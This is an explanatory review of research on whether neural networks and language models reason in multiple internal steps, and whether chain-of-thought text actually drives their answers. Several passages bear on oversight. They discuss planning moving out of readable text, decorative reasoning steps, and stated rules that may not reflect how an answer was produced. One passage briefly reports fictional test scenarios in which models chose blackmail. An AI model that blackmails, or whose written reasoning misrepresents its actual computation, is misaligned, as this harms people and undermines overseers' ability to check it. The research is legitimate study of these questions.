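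Fine-tuning, or further training on the task, let the best large models go only two steps deeper, with erratic results at the limit. At depth 5, GPT-4o succeeded with two, three, five and ten branches but was at chance with four, while Qwen3-32B succeeded only with four and five. This looks more like luck in training than a fixed limit on what the models can compute. The small transformer was also trained on far more graphs (100,000) than the 32-billion-parameter models (2,000) or GPT-4o (100). Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would remove the depth limit, because performance collapses so abruptly from one depth to the next, but they can't rule it out.

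OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers turned off its written reasoning and put three solved examples in the prompt. Its skill fell gradually with depth, averaging 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6, and was indistinguishable from guessing at depth 8. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-5.4 was trained on, so its score measures what it can carry out in one pass and is little evidence of what a model can discover from final answers.

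The fine-tuned models learned something general. Those trained at depth 5 could do better than chance on graphs up to depth 8, while training directly on depths 6, 7 and 8 achieved nothing. The models' mistakes on deeper graphs support this. When Qwen2.5-7B was wrong, 95% of its answers were nodes on the correct branch but too close to the target, like answering 1 instead of 5 in the example. This mistake fits a model that traces the path back from the target and stops too early, but not one that guesses among the source's neighbours.

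### Representing a procedure and discovering it

A network can fail because no setting of its weights would solve the task, or because training doesn't find a setting that would. Xu and colleagues have direct evidence that training explains some of the small transformer's failures. They first taught it to write out the path from the target back to the answer. Then they deleted the written steps from the training examples one at a time, so the network had to do more of the work internally. Trained this way, it was perfect at depth 6 with two branches, although it couldn't learn even depth 4 from final answers alone. With three or more branches it still failed beyond depth 3, so the network's size may also matter.

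Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, explain why the solution is so hard to discover. If it has five steps and each could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 possible combinations. A combination with four correct operations usually ends at the wrong node, so it does no better than one with none correct. Because training proceeds by small improvements, it has almost nothing to build on until all five operations are correct.

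Two transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, were each trained on 200,000 star graphs. All three fitted the training data perfectly but chose the correct branch of new graphs no more often than chance.

These networks had to produce the path from the source to the target. In ordinary next-token training, a network predicts each node while seeing the correct earlier ones, so after the first node it only has to find the link leading on from the last node and copy the node at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. When they started a trained network on a randomly chosen branch, it nearly always followed that branch to the end, whether or not the target was there. When they had networks produce the path in reverse, from the target to the source, the networks learned the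 task.

The total failure and Xu's partial success are compatible. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failures occur even on graphs with only two branches and a path length of 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the source in that length, so it equals a depth of 4 in Xu's terms, and the small transformer failed at that depth too. Xu's training examples contained only the first node, which made the Clever Hans cheat impossible. The cheat therefore can't fully explain the failure, and a lack of feedback on the intermediate steps seems to be enough to cause it.

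Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much further by changing the training examples. They gave a six-layer transformer more varied graphs, with one-way links, and asked for the next node on a path to the goal. They trained copies of the same network on different mixtures of graphs. A copy trained on ordinary random graphs, which mostly needed only one or two steps of look-ahead, already did poorly at five. A copy that saw every look-ahead from 1 to 20 equally often was nearly perfect across that range. Xu and colleagues cite this result as at least fifteen latent steps.

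The mixture helps because learning the first step alone is enough to improve performance on the easy graphs. A slightly harder graph then needs only one more repetition of a step the network can already do. The same explanation probably applies to Brinkmann's network, which learned from complete paths without picking up the Clever Hans shortcut. Saparov's results are hard to compare directly with Xu's, since Saparov's networks saw 883 million examples and could attend in both directions. Within Saparov's study, though, the architecture stayed the same, so the difference in results came from the examples.

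Saparov and colleagues found that the trained networks use each node's position to store a set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges these sets, so their range can double from one layer to the next. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar doubling for a related search task. But Saparov's networks didn't always merge the largest sets available, which helps explain why one trained on problems of up to 12 steps could solve those with 13 or 14 but no more.

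Good training examples weren't always enough. As the graphs grew, fewer of Saparov's training runs succeeded, and neither larger networks nor writing out the search solved the problem. Written steps did make star graphs easy, even at depth 20, but tracing a path back through a star graph never requires a choice.

### Shortcuts that pass the usual tests

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues describe networks that pass their tests for the wrong reason. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes to predict which pairs of nodes had a path between them. The networks got every pair right on almost every new random graph, but on almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

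The shortcut was to count each node's links. In a random graph, two nodes with many links each probably belong to the same large cluster, so the network can classify them as connected without finding a path. The network had enough layers to use the correct procedure instead. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can follow paths of up to 3^*L* steps, so two layers can follow nine steps, the length of the test chains.

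The cause was that some training graphs were too hard. When two connected nodes are more than nine steps apart, the correct procedure can't detect the connection, but the shortcut can still predict it. Training on these graphs therefore strengthened the shortcut. After the researchers removed the graphs with longer paths, the same kind of network handled the two chains. Training worked best when the longest paths matched the network's limit. One-layer networks, whose limit is three steps, generalised worse when trained only on paths of up to two.

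The order of the equations within each arithmetic training problem can make the same kind of difference. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems in arithmetic modulo 23, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, and required it to give the last value immediately. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the network solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never trained on either length. Activation patching showed that it computed each intermediate value and used it in the next step.

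When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations, the same architecture solved only about 40% of five-step problems. It had learned to add and subtract the numbers directly, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which works in any order unless an equation subtracts a variable. In b = 3 − a, for example, the signs of the numbers that make up *a* have to flip. Accuracy on five-step problems was 90–92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 9–20% when one did, and 2–3% when four did, compared with about 4% for random guessing. The network trained on ordered equations had learned a real procedure, but it never had to work out which equation came next, so the procedure is narrower than its scores suggest.

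*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a copying task in which a network can get every training example right with a shortcut that relies on position alone, but the shortcut fails when the spacing changes. The paper proves that sufficiently varied training data lead the network to a general copying mechanism instead.

Leaving out one combination of rules tests generalisation more directly, similar to p.b.'s proposal to remove one tactical pattern from a chess network's training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) does this for pairs of operations on binary numbers. Over 49 withheld pairs, a small transformer averaged 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for the best method that only interpolates between training examples. The transformer therefore did more than match similar cases, but its success varied widely. It scored only 28.2% on one pair that begins by shifting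 a number to the right. A right shift discards the last digit, so approximate rules could also fit all the training examples.

### What small, clean experiments leave open

These experiments show that training can produce networks whose answers depend on chains of intermediate results, but not how often this happens in a large model that learned thousands of tasks from mixed text. Llama-3-8B learned arithmetic from such text, and Nikankin and colleagues found many partial rules inside it rather than a single procedure. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that even their one-layer network took a lot of manual work to understand.

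Two small networks can also solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings changed the circuit a network learned for modular addition. One-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for modulo 113, while Nanda's transformer used five.

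Clean tasks can make a procedure unusually easy to learn. Brinkmann's network had one token for a node at the start of a link and another for the same node at the end, and ordinary language doesn't provide such separate tokens. The detailed analysis also covered only trees whose links were listed from the leaves upwards.

Star graphs are unnatural in the opposite direction, because they remove every hint. Someone writing a proof or a program can often tell that one approach looks more promising than another, and a network could learn from such hints long before it could plan five steps ahead. Networks may therefore be able to plan further ahead on everyday problems than on star graphs. This matters to Xu and colleagues because a model that can't plan far internally has to write its plans down, where people can check them. Their experiment with deleted steps is a reason for caution, since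 it moved some of that planning back inside the network.

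## Tests that change the problem given to a language model

Researchers usually can't choose which examples to leave out of a leading language model's training, as they can with a small network, but they can change the questions they give it. One approach changes a problem's surface but keeps the reasoning it requires, for example by replacing the digits in a puzzle with unfamiliar symbols. A model that works the problem out should do about as well as before, while one that relies on surface features should do worse. The opposite approach keeps the surface similar but changes the reasoning required. For example, changing a few words can turn a well-known riddle into an ordinary question. A model that still gives the riddle's answer has probably relied on the question's resemblance to the riddle.

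Researchers can also make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. The procedure for solving it stays the same, but the model is less likely to have seen the answer. The same approach works for other networks. For a chess network, for example, researchers alter the position on the board.

A drop in accuracy can have causes that have nothing to do with reasoning, so a sound test needs some controls:

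- People answer the same items. If they fail too, the failure doesn't set the model apart.
- Researchers check whether the model saw the original items in training.
- The model has enough room to write its answer.
- Every item has a solution, and the answer key accepts every valid one.
- The model is current, because results can go out of date within months.

None of the studies below has all five.

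### Right answers and the rules behind them

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids, with 30 puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler. ARC-AGI-1 is a well-known test on which models had already outscored people.

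Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave these puzzles to three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). In the text version, each grid is a table of digits that stand for colours. The models had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words, and the researchers scored the two separately. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time.

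In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to find which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which happens to work for that puzzle.

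With the puzzles given as text, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude would have reached 72.5% if the scoring had allowed other grid formats. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% right. But 31.6% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In a separate run in which o3 could also use Python, it scored 75.6%, and about 27% of its right answers came with such a rule.

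The comparison with people is less precise than these figures suggest, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. If only right answers with the intended rule count, o3 solved about 53% of the puzzles and people solved between 54% and 68%. People were probably ahead, but the margin could be tiny or as large as 15 percentage points. People might also have used the digits if they had seen tables of digits, which Beger and colleagues acknowledge nobody has tested. They object to treating high scores on the text version as proof of humanlike abstraction.

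An unintended rule can still involve reasoning. In one case, o3's rule was to delete the background colour from every row, find the shortest repeating unit across the rows, and then find the shortest one down the grid. Each step after the first uses the result of the one before. But the rule doesn't refer to objects, so it would probably fail on variations that a person would find trivial. The study is therefore better evidence about how far the models' rules would generalise than about whether the models reasoned.

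It also depends on the stated rule being the one the model used. The rules matched the grids in more than 90% of the cases examined, but a model could write a rule to fit a grid it produced in some other way. Testing whether the text a model writes causes its answer requires different experiments. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the overall percentages hardly changed, but only 54–56% of puzzles got the same category of rule all three times.

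With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how well the models had grasped the rules. o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right, or 29.2% when it could use image-processing software through Python, but in the Python run it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the rule for 23.5% of the puzzles, while Claude got 6.9% right and stated the rule for 14.4%. Many failures came from poor vision, such as misjudging the size of a grid or putting an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

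The researchers also ran a small test that changed only how the puzzles were written. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and & and gave GPT-5.2 the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Its accuracy in two runs fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process, so shuffling which digit stands for which colour would have been a cleaner test. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its accuracy, so most of its success there didn't depend on the digits.

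### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They used four puzzles that can grow without any change in the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

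A simulator checked every move. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

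Two further results were harder to explain. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well under the length limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, made no real difference.

The number of moves required couldn't by itself explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the model's performance followed its training data more closely than the puzzle's difficulty. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article on the website of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, took the results as further proof that even reasoning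 models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team had included such puzzles in its experiment and counted the models' answers as failures.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the longer solutions exceed the models' output limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 15, which need 32,767 moves and over 300,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

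These objections are correct for the largest puzzles but don't explain where the collapse began. Lawsen estimates that a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. He concedes that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short, citing one output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that with eight disks the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255, which stopping early would not explain. Performance on River Crossing also still collapsed at three pairs, where neither objection applies.

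Asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi removes the problem of output length but makes overlap with the training data more likely. Writing such a program is a standard programming exercise, so a model could recall the code without working anything out.

The sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks, because occasional slips could produce it. A model that follows the right procedure but makes a mistake on 1% of its moves would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. If this were the explanation, the first mistake should come at about the same move however many disks there are. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve, though that comparison uses at most 25 attempts at each size. A constant error rate doesn't explain the shorter chains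 of thought either.

The Apple study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a known procedure over a few hundred steps. The study includes no human results, and many people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, so it is poor evidence that the models lacked something people have.

### Whether newer models still fail

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong", and blamed them on a peculiarity in how outdated models were trained. He said that models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the problem. No one seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model, so for those puzzles his statement is the only evidence. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory had published similar findings, told the magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm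 reliably, whether or not one calls that reasoning.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun, though it used slightly older models. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four others on increasingly large versions of nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They again found that accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond some size. They reason that a model following a real procedure would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests the model is using heuristics. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which gives every move the same chance of being right, also predicts a sharp fall as disks are added.

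Newer models have improved quickly on other puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) includes tests of leading language models on hard sudoku, hard mazes and a puzzle set called Snowflake. In April 2026, three models got 200 puzzles of each type and solved none. In October, newer models got 50 of each:

| Model | Sudoku | Snowflake | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (April) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
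| Claude Opus 5.5 (October) | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 68% | 100% | 26% |

Many of the remaining sudoku failures were technical. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of output tokens on 14 puzzles, and the service running GPT-6 Astra returned an error on 6. Excluding those puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75% and GPT-6 Astra solved 77%. Running out of tokens is a less likely explanation for the maze failures, because Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of about 14,000 tokens on mazes, compared with 51,000 on sudoku.

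Technical failures can affect any test that needs long answers. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested models on 300 logic puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as with reasoning turned off, but 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before the model returned an answer. The best model solved 27.0% of the puzzles when it had to answer directly.

By October, language models could solve some of these sudoku puzzles, although the April scores could have been used to argue that they couldn't solve any. The October results don't settle the dispute over Apple's study, because they come from puzzles of fixed difficulty and can't show whether accuracy collapses at some larger size.

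### Riddles without the trick

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain. They made 30 such pairs, each with a real riddle and a nearly identical question that has a literal answer. Nine models answered every item ten times. A hundred adults each answered six items, and the researchers discarded any that the participant already knew.

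The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals. Of the models' mistakes on altered riddles, 90.8% came from answering as if the riddle still had a trick.

This study checks unusually well for training overlap. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, as one would expect if models were recalling answers.

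But individual models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles and solved nearly all the originals. On the altered riddles, Claude scored 34.6%, while Gemini scored 86.0%, above the human average. A model can evidently memorize a riddle and still solve an altered version, so the failure isn't common to all language models.

The test also gave the models little chance to work out their answers. None ran with extended reasoning turned on, and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, while people had no time limit. A few items are also debatable. For example, the answer key accepts only 25 December for "when is the end of Christmas?", though some people would say Twelfth Night. The results are good evidence that most of these models' quick answers are based on how a riddle looks, but they don't show how the same models would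 answer with time to check.

### Everyday and textbook logic

Reasoning models can also make the opposite mistake and read an everyday question as a logic exercise. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns, and asked models whether the conclusion follows. Textbook logic and everyday judgement agree on some of the patterns but not others. One argument starts from the fact that 2 + 2 isn't 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. This is valid in classical logic, where a conditional with a false first part counts as true, but hardly anyone would accept it in conversation. Conversely, most people would infer from "You may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake, but standard formal systems don't allow this inference.

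The study compared four reasoning models with three ordinary ones, all with publicly available weights. Two pairs, from the Olmo and Qwen families, each shared a starting model but differed in their later training. The reasoning models were nearly perfect when logic and everyday judgement agreed, but tended to follow textbook logic when the two disagreed. On arguments like the one about the blue car, they almost never gave the everyday answer. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps often came closer to everyday judgement, including some that shared a starting model with their reasoning counterparts.

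Telling the models to use common sense worked only partly, while telling them to follow formal logic worked better. Ozeki and colleagues scored each model on the disputed items by subtracting its share of everyday answers from its share of textbook answers, so −1 means always everyday and +1 means always textbook. With the common-sense instruction, no model scored much below −0.65, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models stayed near zero.

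These results don't seem to count against the models' ability to reason. On one item of this type, Qwen's reasoning model rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P or Q", checked that this must be true when P is false, and answered yes. This derivation is correct in classical logic, and a model guided by what sounds plausible would have answered no. The model may lack a way to determine when to use this procedure. The layout of a premise followed by a conclusion could prompt a formal reading, much as the wording of a riddle prompts a search for tricks. The study had no human participants. It took its everyday answers from research in logic and linguistics, and people asked the same questions in the same format might have disagreed more than the labels allow.

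### When people fail the altered version too

Studdiford and Lupyan similarly gave people and models everyday scenarios in which changing one word can reverse the right answer. For example, turning on the stove warms soup on the stove but not soup on the table. People were right 92% of the time when the expected change followed, and 79% of the time in nearly identical scenarios where it didn't. In scenarios about moving something, their accuracy fell from 88% to 70%.

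The form of the question mattered too. People who read that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove could usually work out that it was on the table. When they read that the soup was on the table and had to say what happened to it, many answered incorrectly. Someone with a reliable mental model of the scene should be able to answer both questions correctly.

Carelessness doesn't explain these errors well. Studdiford and Lupyan recruited a second group of 70 people and later repeated the questions these people had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes, and some defended their wrong answers.

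Many of the scenarios that were hard for people were also hard for the models. The model that best matched people, gemma-4-12b, was right only 61% of the time, but its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question form. The similarity remained after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than people, and their results were less similar to people's.

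### What a pass or a failure can show

In both the soup problem and the cowboy problem, a small change of wording alters the right answer, and many models miss the change. The tests are almost the same, and only the human results show that they support opposite conclusions. Most people notice that the cowboy left on Monday, so a model's failure there is evidence that it lacks a procedure that people have. A model that fails the soup problem is making a mistake that many people also make.

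Researchers can also compare a model with a program known to follow the right procedure. A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi would fail at 15 disks if its output stopped at 64,000 tokens, and no program could solve the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs. A model's failure on those items is therefore not evidence that it doesn't follow the right procedure. Failure at three pairs is more informative, because a simple search program solves that puzzle easily.

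Passing a test of this kind rules out only the shortcuts that its designers thought of. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the altered riddles shows that it didn't treat everything that looks like a riddle as a trick question, but it may have learned from similar altered riddles in training. GPT-5.2's results with symbols show that it didn't depend entirely on the order of the digits, but it could still have used a rule about how densely a shape fills its rectangle, which works just as well with symbols. Similarly, tests on random graphs did not reveal that the small networks were judging connections by counting links. Revealing this required graphs on which counting links gives the wrong answer.

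## Whether written reasoning steps produce the answer

Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule behind a puzzle, but couldn't tell whether the models had used that rule to produce their answer grids. The same doubt applies to everything a reasoning model writes before its answer. The chain of thought could be the computation itself, like the carries a person writes above a sum, or a report of a computation that takes place in the activations. It could also help in other ways, since extra tokens let a network do more computation and related words may make a remembered solution more likely.

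These possibilities predict different results when researchers change the text and check the answer:

| What the text is | Delete a needed step | Corrupt a step | Replace the text with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computation | Answer goes wrong unless the model redoes the step | Error carries through to the answer | Benefit disappears |
| A report | No change | No change | No change |
| Room to compute | Little change if enough tokens remain | No change | Benefit remains |
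| A prompt for recall | Little change if related words remain | Little change | Most of the benefit disappears |

A single chain of reasoning can contain several kinds of passages, so a result about one step may not hold for the next. The experiments also require the full text of the chain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains, as Quanta Magazine notes, so most of the evidence comes from other developers' models.

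### Irrelevant text that still helps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) in Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested whether the steps have to be about the problem. They trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Some networks learned from mazes and paths alone. Others also learned to write out a search by A\*, a standard algorithm that always explores next the square with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. A\* has exact rules, so a program can check every line of the search that a network writes. The rest trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the search from a different maze.

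On mazes without loops, networks trained only on paths solved 10.0%, those trained on correct searches solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped searches solved 83.3%. On mazes with randomly placed walls, networks trained on swapped searches solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct ones. None of the searches that the swapped networks wrote was valid for the maze they were solving, so the text can't have been the computation that solved the maze. Writing it still clearly helped, perhaps because the network could process the maze in its activations while it wrote.

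The other networks may still have used their correct searches. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of their correct paths came with a search that was valid in every line. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the figure would be 100% if a valid search reliably predicted a correct path, but that standard is too strict, since one bad line makes a whole search invalid. They have a better argument from reinforcement learning, where rewarding correct paths raised accuracy on the random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

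Dots are an even simpler replacement for written reasoning steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a four-layer transformer lists of short digit strings and asked whether any three of them add to zero in every position, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do. With 12 strings, the network was right 100% of the time when it wrote a row of dots first and 66% of the time, close to guessing, when it answered immediately. One layer can add a different pair of strings at each dot, and the next layer can look for a third string that completes the sum.

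The network learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples listed the sums of pairs, which don't depend on one another. When later steps in the written examples depended on earlier ones, the dots gave no benefit in eight of nine training runs. This fits the theorems on what one pass can compute, because dots give a transformer more positions but no more layers (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026).

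Commercial models from 2023 did not benefit from filler dots, but some larger models now do, without being trained to use them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 small systems of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for 3da − 79. The answer is 164, with da = 81 as an intermediate value. Dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. On sums of two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points.

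Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values from the activations at the dots. They then copied those activations from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place among the tokens the model might write next. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it became the first problem's answer in only 6.4%. So the answer depends on the activations at the dots, but when copying them changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation instead of redirecting it.

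Dots helped even though these equations depend on one another. The chain is short enough to fit within the model's layers. The values appeared in the same order from layer to layer as they did without dots, but were spread over more positions.

### Which steps carry the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a chain affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, interrupted the model with the words "The final result is", and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was needed, and once with the earlier steps corrupted too, to test whether it could lead to the answer with less support. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

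score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps corrupted|)

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps and asking the model again hardly affected accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps sharply reduced it.

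A reasoning step can affect the answer by changing what the model writes next, and interrupting the model hides this effect. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish. For each sentence in 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. They compared the final answers from the two sets, counting continuations in the second set only if the model wrote something different in place of the sentence. Calculations mattered most when the model had to answer at once, but plans and changes of approach mattered more when it could finish.

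One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits at four bits each, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. The model's expected accuracy fell until the thirteenth sentence, where it wrote a plan to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Forcing the model to answer right after the thirteenth sentence wouldn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't yet calculated anything better than 20.

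Zhao and colleagues' deletion test has a similar limitation, because deleting a plan from a finished chain leaves the calculations it led to. The 30% to 60% figure is therefore better evidence of how much text is redundant once the chain is written than of how much the model could have skipped. Some of the text could be skipped, though. After training on its own shortened chains, the smaller model Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its 88% accuracy on the competition problems while its average chain fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the paper incorrectly gives the reduction as 66%).

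Artificial edits to written reasoning can also understate how much it affects the answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied fictional scenarios in which models sometimes chose blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern, or similar sentences from other reasoning chains, had little effect on that choice. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point. A corrupted step may therefore fail to change an answer because it doesn't fit the surrounding text.

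Some answers still depend heavily on the written steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by the small model Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school word problems and 64.5% of the time on harder multistep arithmetic. The rate rose similarly for Llama-3.1-8B, from about 12% to 78%. Inserting misleading statements into Gemma's solutions to the same kind of arithmetic led to wrong answers 18.6% of the time, so most of the errors came from the changed number and not from the disruption. A small model trained on the output of a reasoning model made fewer errors of this kind and more often appeared to correct the corrupted step.

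The low error rate on easy problems shows that the model could recover from a corrupted step. It doesn't establish Jia and Mu's conclusion that the text is decorative on those problems, because the model kept writing after the corrupted step, and the correct steps it wrote next may have produced the answer. Similarly, a person who spots a mistake in their notes and recalculates is still using the notes. The high error rate on hard arithmetic is good evidence that the model used the numbers it had written.

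### Deep lines and shallow choices in four-in-a-row

When a model writes out possible future moves in its chain of thought about a game, researchers can test whether the move it chooses depends on them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves. The researchers had access to the full text of the chains for fourteen of the models, 9,696 chains in total.

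GPT-5 turned each chain into a tree. The first level held the moves the model had considered, the next held the replies it had considered to each move, and so on. In a check on 140 chains, GPT-5's tree matched a human annotator's exactly in 75% of cases, and most mismatches were small. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases.

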